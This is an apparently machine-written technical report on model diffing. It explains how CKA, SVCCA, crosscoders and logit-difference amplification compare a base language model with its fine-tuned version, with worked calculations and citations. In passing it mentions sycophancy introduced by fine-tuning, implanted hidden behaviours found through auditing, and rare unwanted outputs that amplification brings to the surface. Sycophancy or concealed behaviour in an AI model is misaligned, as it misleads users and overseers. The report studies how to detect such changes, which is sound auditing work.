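# Comparing fine-tuned and base models with CKA, SVCCA, crosscoders and logit-difference amplification

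## What the four methods compare, and the question each answers

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model. A developer takes a model that has learned to continue text of every kind and trains it on a smaller set of examples to get a chat assistant, a coding model, or a model that refuses certain requests. The developer knows which examples went in, but it is harder to know what the model learned from them, and some of it can be unwelcome. For example, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) names sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as a behaviour that fine-tuning often introduces.

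Model diffing is the study of how two related models differ, usually one model before and after fine-tuning. This report covers four main tools for the comparison. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) each give a single score for how similar a layer is in the two models. A crosscoder produces a list of internal features, sorted into those both models share and those only one has. Logit-difference amplification exaggerates the change in the outputs until rare behaviour becomes common enough to notice. "Base model" means the model before a given round of training, even if earlier rounds had already made it a chat model.

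### From tokens to sampled text

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token, and its layers then revise these vectors one after another. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer does this in two moves. An attention module carries information between positions, so that the vector for "bank" can take in an earlier "river". A small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both modules add their result to the vector that was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the step as follows, leaving out a normalisation:

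$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after that layer's attention module has added its output but before the MLP has. This running vector is the residual stream. After layer 20, it equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of twenty attention modules and twenty MLPs, so researchers usually measure activations there.

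An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer for a given token. If a model's residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, running 1,000 tokens through it produces a table with 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns at each layer. CKA, SVCCA and crosscoders all start from two such tables, one per model, recorded on the same text. Individual columns seldom mean much. As Barez and colleagues explain, no operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so a concept can lie along any direction, that is, any weighted mix of columns. A method that examined the columns one at a time would therefore miss most concepts.

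After the last layer the model turns the final vector into logits: one raw score for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities,

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}$$

where $\ell_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Raise the last logit from 0 to 1 and that token's probability goes to 0.212, while the other two shrink to make room. Add 5 to all three and nothing happens, because only the gaps between logits count.

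A sampling program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one. A token with a probability of one in a thousand appears about once in a thousand draws from the same position. Someone who reads a few dozen answers will most likely never see it, although its logit can be read on every run.

### What fine-tuning alters

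Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which are the numbers in its attention modules, MLPs and lookup tables. It leaves the architecture unchanged, and usually the vocabulary too. Given the same text, the new weights produce different activations and therefore different logits, which sometimes change the words the model outputs.

There is some reason to expect fine-tuning to change a model only modestly. It typically takes far less computation than the original training, as Minder and colleagues note, so it should leave most of the model's internal mechanisms in place. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues cite an experiment by Kissane and colleagues in which a dictionary of features learned from a base model's activations largely still worked on its fine-tuned versions. *Logit Grafting* (ICML 2026) found that the shift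 in output logits from post-training is sparse. But this evidence is not conclusive, and even a small change can be harmful. Minder and colleagues say that conclusive evidence is also missing for the popular view that fine-tuning mostly repurposes abilities the model already had.

If the change is small, it makes sense to study only what changed. Anthropic's post *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to software review, where a programmer checking an update to a million lines of code uses a "diff" program to find the 50 lines that changed and reads only those. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea of diffing neural networks to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018.

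The analogy is imperfect because a programmer can read a changed line of code, but nobody can read the very long list of small numbers produced by subtracting one model's weights from another's. Some researchers do work on those numbers directly. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, for example, isolates implanted behaviour by reducing each matrix of weight differences to its dominant direction. The four methods here instead run both models on text and compare the results at one of three levels.

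### Geometry, features, outputs

Each token's activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A layer's geometry is the arrangement of these points, including which are close together and in which directions they spread out most or least. SVCCA, introduced by Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues in *SVCCA* (2017), keeps the main directions of spread in each model, pairs them across the two models so that they correlate as strongly as possible, and averages the correlations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced CKA to the study of neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). CKA measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each model, then checks how well the two sets of similarities agree. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, lists CKA among the most widely used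 measures of its kind.

Researchers developed CKA and SVCCA mainly to find out whether networks that start from different random weights end up with similar representations. Two such networks have no common coordinates, so a useful score has to ignore rotations of the activations. A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so we would expect the two to resemble each other closely even before measuring. Barez and colleagues exclude CKA and SVCCA from their definition of model diffing, which they reserve for methods that find concrete features or circuits (groups of connected components that carry out a computation).

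Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024 for that finer comparison. It is a large dictionary of features, each ideally matching one concept, and it rebuilds every activation as a sum of a few of them. Each feature has a single strength on a given token but two directions, one for the base model and one for the fine-tuned model. If the base model's direction has almost no length, fine-tuning may have added the feature. In their first trial, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, a dictionary of 1 million features contained between four and five thousand features exclusive to each model. They could not readily interpret most of these. Minder and colleagues later showed that a crosscoder can also make a feature look exclusive to one model when both have it, so an apparently exclusive feature may not be a real difference between the models.

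Logit-difference amplification compares the models' outputs without examining their internals. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath proposed it in 2025 in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from the interpretability company Goodfire. At each sampling step, they push the fine-tuned model's logits further in the direction training had already moved them, then draw the next token from the result. They describe this as a way to ask what the model would do if the update had gone further in the same direction.

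| Method | Question it answers | Form of the answer | Access it needs | What someone must train | What it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Do the two models arrange the same inputs alike at this layer? | One score from 0 to 1 per layer | Activations of both models on the same text | Nothing | Which concept changed, and whether the change affects behaviour |
| SVCCA | Do the main directions of the two layers match after the best linear alignment? | One average correlation per layer, with the matched pairs of directions behind it | Activations of both models on the same text | Nothing | What a direction stands for, and what happened in the minor directions it drops |
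| Crosscoder | Which features do the models share, and which does only one have? | A list of features, each with a relative decoder norm (0 to 1, about 0.5 for shared) | Activations of both models on a large body of text | The crosscoder, anew for each pair of models and layer | Whether an exclusive feature is really new or drives behaviour, without further tests |
| Logit-difference amplification | What might the fine-tuned model do, rarely, because of its training? | Sampled text for someone to read or classify | Full logits of both models at every step, and a shared vocabulary | Nothing | How common the behaviour is without amplification, unless an estimation step follows, and what inside the model produces it |

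Both models have to process exactly the same tokens, or a difference in the readings could come from the text. For amplification, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) lists the requirements as two checkpoints (saved versions of the model), one tokenizer, and each model's complete next-token distribution after the same preceding tokens. Developers have this access to their own models, and so does anyone working with models whose weights are public. An outsider who can only send prompts to a company's service and read the replies generally does not.

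Such an outsider can still compare the replies, for instance by having another language model read many pairs and describe the differences, but this can miss what fine-tuning changed. In one test in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), the fine-tuned model answered as if its user were a woman, without stating this. Neither of the two methods tested detected this behavior, and both instead reported that the answers were shorter and sloppier.

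The methods also differ in how much compute they need. Raghu and colleagues promoted SVCCA as computationally efficient because, unlike some earlier approaches, it needs no extra network for each comparison. CKA doesn't need one either, but crosscoders do. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, call methods of this type computationally prohibitive, though they were promoting a lighter alternative that uses only logits, and Minder and colleagues were able to use a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, a small public model. Whether a crosscoder requires too much compute depends on the size of the model and the researchers' budget.

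### Two meanings of "logit difference"

In model diffing, a logit difference compares two models on the same token. Kocher and colleagues define it as the fine-tuned model's logit for a token minus the base model's, after the same text. Much other interpretability work uses the term for the difference between two tokens' logits in one model, such as the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's.

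Suppose the text is "The capital of France is". The base model gives "Paris" a logit of 18 and "Lyon" 12, while the fine-tuned model gives them 17 and 14. Here, "logit difference" means the fine-tuned model's logit minus the base model's for the same token, which is −1 for "Paris" and +2 for "Lyon". The term can also mean the gap between two tokens' logits within one model, which is 6 in the base model and 3 in the fine-tuned one. The gap narrowed by 3 because "Lyon" gained 3 relative to "Paris". Amplification scales the differences between models, which also changes the gaps between tokens. Reichherzer and colleagues show that the gap between any two tokens changes linearly with the amplification strength.

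Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the order above, subtracting the fine-tuned model from the base model, because they study safety training and want to bring back the failures it suppressed. They also use log-probabilities instead of logits. This does not affect the sampling, because after any given text, a token's logit and log-probability differ by the same amount for every token, and that amount cancels.

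### An invented pair of models

We can do a calculation for each method using a made-up example with round numbers. At one layer, the base model's activations vary along 100 uncorrelated directions, each with mean 0 and variance 1 across tokens. Fine-tuning leaves these unchanged and adds one new direction, along which the base model's activations are always 0. In the fine-tuned model, activations along the new direction are 5 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, and are uncorrelated with those along the original 100. On relevant prompts, the new direction raises the probability of one unwanted token from 0.0001 to 0.001.

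Averaged over all tokens, the change is tiny. The new direction has a mean of 0.05 and a variance of $0.01 \times 25 - 0.05^2 = 0.2475$, which is about a quarter of one percent of the layer's total variance of 100.2475. The change is much larger on the tokens where the new direction fires. The squared length of an activation there averages 125, and the new direction contributes 25 of that, or a fifth.

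The change in the outputs is also large in one sense and small in another. The unwanted token has become ten times as likely. Its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of all other tokens combined, rose from −9.21 to −6.91, so its logit rose by 2.30 if the other logits didn't change. But even a tester who knows which prompts to try and samples at the right position has less than a 10% chance of seeing the token in 100 draws, and needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance.

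A perfect crosscoder for this pair would contain 101 features, 100 shared and one exclusive. In real layers, however, variance is spread very unevenly across directions. Raghu and colleagues could keep just 25 of the 512 dimensions in one layer of an image-recognition network and lose almost no accuracy. Real fine-tuning also tends to change many existing directions slightly at once, whereas the invented case adds one direction and changes nothing else.

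## Computing CKA and SVCCA for a base and a fine-tuned model

Most of the work in computing CKA or SVCCA lies in building the two tables of activations. A comparison goes in this order:

1. Choose the texts. The score describes the two models on these texts only. If fine-tuning changed how a model handles medical questions, a sample of sports reports may show nothing.
2. Run both models on identical tokens. Each model should read the same fixed text instead of writing its own. If the fine-tuned model expects chat formatting, use the formatting for both models or for neither. Row 500 of one table has to come from the same token as row 500 of the other, with the same text before it.
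3. Record activations at the same place in both models. "The same layer" is not precise enough, because a layer has many places to measure. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) samples 11 of them in each layer, inside the attention module and the MLP. The residual stream after the layer is the usual choice.
4. Choose the token positions. One option is to stack every token of every text, leaving out padding (filler tokens that make the texts in a batch equally long). Another is to keep one row per text, either the last token's activation or the average over the text. This leaves far fewer rows.
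5. Centre the columns. For each model separately, subtract from every column its mean over all the rows.
6. Compute the score from the two centred tables.
7. Repeat for every layer and plot the scores. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) does this for four language models of different depths. It plots each score against the layer's number divided by the total number of layers, so that the curves line up.

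Steps 4 and 5 can together produce a misleading CKA score. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) uses CKA to compare the input and output of each layer, and for some models it represents each text by its opening special token. Before the first layer, this token has the same vector in every text, so subtracting the mean leaves only zeros. CKA came out at about 0, as if the first layer had changed everything. The problem would be worse in a left-to-right model, which most chat models are. The first position in such a model can't attend to later text, so if all texts open with the same token, its activation is identical across texts at every layer.

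Centring can also remove a real difference. If fine-tuning only adds the same vector to every token's activation, subtracting the column means removes it, and both CKA and SVCCA stay at 1. Comparing the two models' mean activations as well can reveal this shift and takes little compute. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares the means for the robot-control model OpenVLA and a further fine-tuned version of it, using cosine similarity at each layer.

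### Linear CKA

The two tables have matching rows, one per token, but their columns may not match, so CKA first compares tokens with each other within each model. Let $X$ be the base model's centred table, with $n$ rows and one column per dimension, and let $Y$ be the fine-tuned model's. The dot product of rows $i$ and $j$ of $X$ measures how similar tokens $i$ and $j$ are in the base model. The $n \times n$ matrix $K = XX^\top$ contains all these dot products, and $L = YY^\top$ contains the same for the fine-tuned model.

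To see whether the matrices agree, multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. If pairs of tokens that are similar in one model are also similar in the other, the sum is large. Kornblith and colleagues point out that it has a simpler form:

$$\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij} = \mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2$$

$\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of $Y^\top X$ is $n-1$ times the covariance between one column of the fine-tuned model's activations and one column of the base model's. Agreement between the two sets of token similarities is therefore equivalent to the total squared covariance between the two sets of columns.

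The sum grows when the activations get larger, so the last step divides it by the highest value it could reach given the sizes of $K$ and $L$:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between $K$ and $L$ if we flatten each matrix into a vector. It equals 1 when $L$ is a positive multiple of $K$, and 0 when every column of one table is uncorrelated with every column of the other.

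In an example with three tokens and one column per model, the base model's centred activations $X$ are 1, 0 and −1, and the fine-tuned model's centred activations $Y$ are 2, −1 and −1. Then $Y^\top X = 2 + 0 + 1 = 3$, $X^\top X = 2$ and $Y^\top Y = 6$, so CKA is $9/(2 \times 6) = 0.75$. This is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two columns, 0.866. CKA extends the squared correlation to tables with more than one column.

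Dividing the numerator by $(n-1)^2$ gives the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a general measure of dependence, so papers often write CKA as a ratio of HSIC values. HSIC can also measure similarity between tokens with functions other than the dot product, such as one that decreases with distance. Kornblith and colleagues found that this alternative gave similar results in most of their experiments, and the linear version, which uses the dot product, has become standard.

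The form with $Y^\top X$ also saves memory. For 100,000 tokens, $K$ has 10 billion entries, while $Y^\top X$ has about 17 million for a model of width 4,096, regardless of the number of tokens. A program can also accumulate $Y^\top X$ batch by batch.

### SVCCA

SVCCA takes the same two centred tables and works in two steps. The first step applies a singular value decomposition to each table. This finds the directions along which the activations vary, ordered from most to least variation, with a singular value $\sigma_i$ measuring the spread along each. Raghu and colleagues keep the leading directions that together account for 99% of the variance and discard the rest as mostly noise. This leaves $k_X$ directions for the base model and $k_Y$ for the fine-tuned model.

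The second step is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a classical statistical method. It looks for a weighted mix of the base model's remaining directions and a weighted mix of the fine-tuned model's whose values across tokens correlate as strongly as possible. That gives the first correlation, $\rho_1$. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the pair before it, and continues until the smaller set runs out. In practice one matrix product does all of this. If the columns of $U_X$ and $U_Y$ hold the tokens' values along the remaining directions, scaled to length 1, the correlations are the singular values of $U_Y^\top U_X$. The score is their average:

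$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{\min(k_X, k_Y)} \sum_i \rho_i$$

SVCCA implementations differ in how they decide which directions to keep, so a reader of someone else's scores should check the rule and the threshold. Variance is proportional to the square of the singular value, but the formula in Raghu and colleagues' appendix adds up the singular values themselves. Suppose a layer has two directions with singular values 10 and 1, and the threshold is 99%. The first direction holds 100/101 of the variance, just over 99%, so a cut by variance drops the second. The first direction holds only 10/11 of the summed singular values, so the appendix's formula keeps both. Some researchers also use a different threshold. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes about 95% as typical.

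The SVCCA score also depends on how the canonical correlations are averaged. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists both the mean correlation and the mean squared correlation as standard. If every correlation is 0.5, the mean is 0.5 and the mean square is 0.25.

A plain average also counts minor and major directions equally. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) proposes projection-weighted CCA, which weights each correlation by how much of the original activations its direction accounts for. On synthetic data with a known shared signal, the plain average fell too low as the share of noise dimensions grew, while the weighted average stayed fairly accurate. The weights come from only one of the two models, so swapping the models can change the score.

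### Rotation, scaling and the choice between the scores

CKA stays the same if we rotate all of one model's activations or multiply them all by one positive number. CCA stays the same under any invertible linear map, a much wider class of changes that includes stretching some directions and shrinking others. SVCCA does too, as long as the stretching doesn't change which directions its SVD step keeps.

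Raghu and colleagues wanted invariance to any invertible linear map because the next layer can undo such a map. If a layer's output is stretched along one direction and the next layer's weights shrink to match, the network still computes the same function. Kornblith and colleagues replied that the size of a direction carries information, because networks that start from different random weights develop similar large directions, and training treats large and small directions differently. A score that ignores size can't distinguish a pair of networks that match only in their largest directions from a pair that match only in their smallest.

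The two scores look alike once we write them in terms of main directions. Let $u_X^i$ be the list of values that the tokens take along the base model's $i$-th main direction, scaled to length 1, let $\lambda_X^i = \sigma_i^2$ measure the spread along that direction, and define $u_Y^j$ and $\lambda_Y^j$ in the same way. Kornblith and colleagues show that the mean squared correlation in CCA, with $p$ directions in the smaller model, is

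$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j} \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j \rangle^2$$

while linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j \rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

CKA, CCA and SVCCA all add up how well each direction in one model matches each direction in the other. CKA weights each match by the variance along both directions, while CCA counts all matches equally. SVCCA ignores directions below its variance cutoff and counts the rest equally.

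The wider invariance is a problem when tokens are scarce. Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a layer is at least as wide as the number of examples, and its activations for those examples are linearly independent, then any score invariant to invertible linear maps gives the same value for every such layer, because some invertible map turns one layer's table of activations exactly into another's. On 4,000 tokens, plain CCA would score a layer 4,096 wide as perfectly similar to random noise of the same width. SVCCA has this problem only at smaller token counts, because only the directions left after its cut count toward the width.

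Kornblith and colleagues compared the scores by training ten copies of a 10-layer image network from different random starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they used each score to find the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time. SVCCA did so 9.9% of the time with the mean correlation and 15.1% with the mean squared correlation, and changing its threshold didn't fix this. Projection-weighted CCA scored 11.1%, and plain CCA scored 1.4% or 10.6%, depending on which of the two means was used.

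That large gap doesn't carry over to transformers. The same researchers repeated the test on ten small translation transformers, using 75,804 tokens, and every method passed. The methods' ranking depended on where in the layer the activations were taken. After the residual addition, linear CKA found the right match 73.6% of the time, against 75.9% or 84.7% for SVCCA and 90.9% or 95.2% for plain CCA. After an earlier scaling step, linear CKA did best of the three, at 95.6%. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared thousands of small recurrent networks and found that SVCCA and CKA grouped the networks similarly.

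None of these tests used a base model and its fine-tuned version. Layer matching should be an easy test for such a pair, and because the two models share coordinates, there is less reason to want any invariance. If fine-tuning rotated a layer's activations but left the next layer's weights unchanged, the next layer would receive quite different input, but CKA between the original and rotated activations would still be 1.

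### Scoring the invented layer

The two scores can be far apart, as they are for the invented pair of models from the previous section. In that example, fine-tuning adds one direction to 100 uncorrelated directions that each have variance 1. The new direction has an activation of 5 on 1% of tokens and a variance of 0.2475.

For CKA, each original direction matches itself and nothing else, so the numerator is $100 \times 1 \times 1 = 100$. The new direction has no counterpart and enters only through the fine-tuned model's half of the denominator:

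$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{100 + 0.2475^2}} = \frac{100}{10 \times 10.003} \approx 0.9997$$

The new direction's share of the variance was already small, and squaring it makes it almost disappear.

For SVCCA, 99 of the base model's directions account for exactly 99% of its variance. The directions have equal variance, so the choice of which one to drop is arbitrary. The fine-tuned layer's total variance is 100.2475, and 99% of that is 99.245, so SVCCA keeps 100 directions. These are the original 100, because the new direction has the least variance. The base model's 99 directions are all among them, so every correlation is 1 and the average is also 1.

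A looser cut wouldn't help, because the average divides by the smaller number of directions and an extra direction in one model has no partner to correlate with. Raghu and colleagues discuss a starker case, in which a layer with 50 directions matches perfectly with two different layers of 200, one with 150 extra directions of noise and the other with 150 extra useful directions. They answered that the 99% cut shows how many directions matter in each layer. But the average correlation doesn't include that count, so anyone who reports an SVCCA score should also give $k_X$ and $k_Y$.

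Now multiply one of the 100 original directions by 10 in the fine-tuned model. Its variance becomes 100, and CKA drops sharply:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{99 \times 1 + 1 \times 100}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{99 + 100^2 + 0.2475^2}} = \frac{199}{10 \times 100.49} \approx 0.20$$

The SVCCA score hardly changes. SVCCA now keeps the enlarged direction and 98 others from the fine-tuned model, and 99 of the 100 directions from the base model. At worst, it drops a different direction from each model, which leaves 98 perfect correlations and one of 0, for an average of $98/99 \approx 0.99$. The table adds four more cases, and all its values assume enough tokens to make chance correlations negligible.

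| How the fine-tuned layer differs from the base layer | CKA | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|
| All activations rotated, or all multiplied by 10 | 1 | 1 |
| The same vector added to every token's activation | 1 | 1 |
| New direction, active on 1% of tokens | 0.9997 | 1 |
| New direction, active on 50% of tokens | 0.85 | 0.99 to 1 |
| One original direction multiplied by 10 | 0.20 | 0.99 to 1 |
| One shared direction with variance 100 in both models, the other 99 unrelated | 0.99 | 0.01 |

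The rows on the new direction show that CKA depends on the choice of texts. If half the tokens come from texts that activate the direction, its variance is 6.25 and CKA falls from 0.9997 to 0.85, even though the models haven't changed. But if every token comes from such texts, the new activation is 5 everywhere, centring removes it, and CKA returns to 1. CKA can therefore detect this change only if the sample includes both texts that activate the direction and texts that don't, while SVCCA doesn't detect it in any mixture.

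In the last row, CKA is almost perfect although 99 of the 100 directions have nothing in common. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) reports this problem in large image networks, where long runs of layers appeared nearly identical. A single direction held most of the variance in those layers, so CKA measured little more than whether the top directions matched. Removing the top direction and recomputing CKA made the pattern almost disappear. The same check takes a few lines of code for a fine-tuned model. If the score changes a lot without the top direction, the original score mostly reflected that direction.

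### How many tokens are enough

With too few tokens, ordinary CKA comes out high even when the two tables are unrelated. The cause is the diagonal of the matrices $K$ and $L$, which contains each token's similarity to itself. Suppose both tables hold independent random numbers with variance 1, $p$ columns wide. The similarity between two different tokens is positive or negative at random, so those products cancel in the sum. Each token's similarity to itself is about $p$ in both models, and those products never cancel. The numerator of CKA is then about $np^2$. The denominator is about $np^2 + n^2p$, where the second term comes from the similarities between different tokens, which no longer cancel once we square them. The ratio is

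$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{unrelated}} \approx \frac{np^2}{np^2 + n^2p} = \frac{p}{n+p}$$

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a more general approximation of the score for noise, which also covers tables of different widths. For two tables with $n$ rows and the same width $p$, it is $p/(n+p+1)$. At a width of 4,096, two tables of pure noise score about 0.80 on 1,000 tokens, 0.29 on 10,000 and 0.04 on 100,000. Averaging over each text leaves one row per text, so with 1,000 texts noise scores about 0.80, however long the texts are.

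Real activations usually have a lower floor than this, because their variance is uneven. To account for this, replace $p$ in the formula with an effective width, $(\sum_i \lambda^i)^2 / \sum_i (\lambda^i)^2$, which is roughly the number of directions that carry much of the variance. For the invented layer, the effective width is 100 before one direction grows tenfold and about 4 afterwards. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a language model's activations raised their ordinary CKA score. This odd result occurs because noise spreads variance over all directions, which raises the effective width and therefore the floor.

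The correction removes the diagonal. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the similarity matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of ones. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith write the unbiased estimator of HSIC, which comes from earlier work by Song and colleagues, as

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

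The last two terms adjust the centring for the missing diagonal. With dot products and centred columns, the bracket simplifies to

$$\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2 - \frac{n}{n-2}\sum_i a_i b_i + \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)\left(\sum_i b_i\right)}{(n-1)(n-2)}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the squared lengths of token $i$'s activation in the two models. For unrelated tables, the sum of $a_i b_i$ almost exactly cancels $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2$. Debiased CKA uses this estimator in place of ordinary HSIC in all three places: $\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,L)$ in the numerator, and the square root of $\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}_1(L,L)$ in the denominator. It can range from −1 to 1, and unrelated activations give values scattered around 0, so a slightly negative score is no cause for alarm.

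The correction makes each HSIC estimate unbiased but not CKA itself, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) states that CKA has no unbiased estimator. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that debiased CKA can also be far too low when researchers record only some of a system's neurons, even if the full representations match perfectly. This problem is common in brain recordings, but with a language model it arises only if someone keeps a random subset of the columns to save storage, which is a reason to keep them all.

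The estimator also works on small batches because its expected value doesn't depend on the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues compute the three HSIC values on batches of 256 examples, average each over all the batches, and then calculate CKA from the averages. They prove that the result converges to the value for the whole dataset. Averaging ordinary CKA scores over batches wouldn't remove the bias, since even noise scores about 0.94 on each batch of 256 tokens at a width of 4,096.

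SVCCA also has a chance level, which the correction to HSIC does not remove. If the cuts keep $k$ directions in each of two unrelated tables, the expected mean squared correlation is $k/(n-1)$. With 2,000 directions and 10,000 tokens, that is 0.20, so typical correlations are around 0.4.

A simple control for both scores is to shuffle the rows of one table, so that each token in the base model is paired with a random token in the fine-tuned model, and compute the score again. Shuffling keeps each table's spread of variance, so the new score is a floor for those activations rather than for idealised noise. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports a CKA of 0.79 between two layers of a robot-control model and 0.02 after shuffling, so very little of the 0.79 can be a sample-size effect. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports debiased CKA of at most 0.00054 for shuffled pairs,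 with 25,000 samples and layers up to 2,048 wide.

The error is easy to miss without this control. Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with brain scans of people looking at the same 720 pictures. Ordinary CKA was clearly positive, but shuffling the pictures lowered it only slightly, so most of the apparent agreement did not depend on what people saw. Debiased CKA was about 0 for the shuffled data and slightly positive in some visual areas when the order was correct.

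Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn the shuffle into a correction for any similarity score. They shuffle many times, take a high quantile of the resulting scores as the new zero, set any score below it to 0 and rescale the others so that a perfect match still scores 1. They also warn against reporting the best match among many layers. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be well above the average. If the reported score is a maximum over layer pairs, the same maximum has to be computed for each shuffle. When Gröger and colleagues applied both corrections to earlier evidence that large models of different kinds converge on similar representations, most of the convergence in CKA and similar scores disappeared. Someone comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version can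 avoid searching over layer pairs by comparing each layer only with its counterpart.

The shuffle treats all rows as interchangeable, but tokens from the same document are not, because neighbouring tokens share a topic and much of their context. 100,000 tokens from 50 long documents therefore provide less independent evidence than 100,000 tokens from 5,000 short ones. When possible, it is better to use more texts and take fewer tokens from each.

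## What a similarity score shows about fine-tuning, and what it misses

From BERT in 2020 to recent chat models, CKA between a base model and its fine-tuned version tends to be near 1 in the early layers and lowest close to the output. The evidence for this pattern is fairly good for models trained on one narrow task. It is much less clear what the pattern means for the models' behavior.

### Most change appears in the later layers

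The early evidence comes from BERT and similar models, which developers usually fine-tuned for a single task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT and a similar model, XLNet, with versions fine-tuned on four such tasks. For both models, CKA between the base and fine-tuned versions was lowest in the top layers. The top layers of each fine-tuned XLNet also differed from every layer of the XLNet models fine-tuned on other tasks, so each task seems to have produced its own representation there.

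Attention patterns also changed most in the top layers. Each pattern is a set of probabilities, so Wu and colleagues compared them using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. *Can BERT eat RuCoLA?* (2023) uses the same divergence to compare pretrained and fine-tuned models, following Hao and colleagues (2020).

Some of the larger change in later layers may have little to do with fine-tuning in particular. A reviewer suggested to Wu and colleagues that it is a natural consequence of backpropagation, the procedure that passes the training signal backwards from the output, and they agreed. Another reason is that the residual stream carries each layer's output forward, so if fine-tuning changed only layer 5, the scores of all later layers could fall too. A low score at layer 20 therefore means that something changed at or before layer 20.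 The drop from one layer to the next is a better clue to where a change starts, although a later layer can also magnify a small earlier difference.

In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) fine-tuned three BERT-like models, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA, on twelve tasks. They used CKA to compare layers by the activations of the token that feeds the classifier. In nearly all the RoBERTa and ALBERT models, the layers formed an early group and a late group, with high CKA within each group and low CKA between them. The early layers resembled those of the base model, while the late layers mostly did not resemble any of its layers. On one task, two ALBERT models fine-tuned with different random seeds had similar late layers, so the change in those layers was not specific to one run.

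If the late layers are nearly alike, most of them may contribute little. Phang and colleagues tested this by removing the top layers and connecting the classifier directly to an earlier one, with no further training. For RoBERTa on Yelp reviews, removing the top four layers lowered the score only from 96.1 to 95.5. ELECTRA's late layers were mostly dissimilar, and removing almost any number of them badly hurt its performance. In these tests, CKA between the layers of one model therefore gave some indication of whether its late layers were needed.

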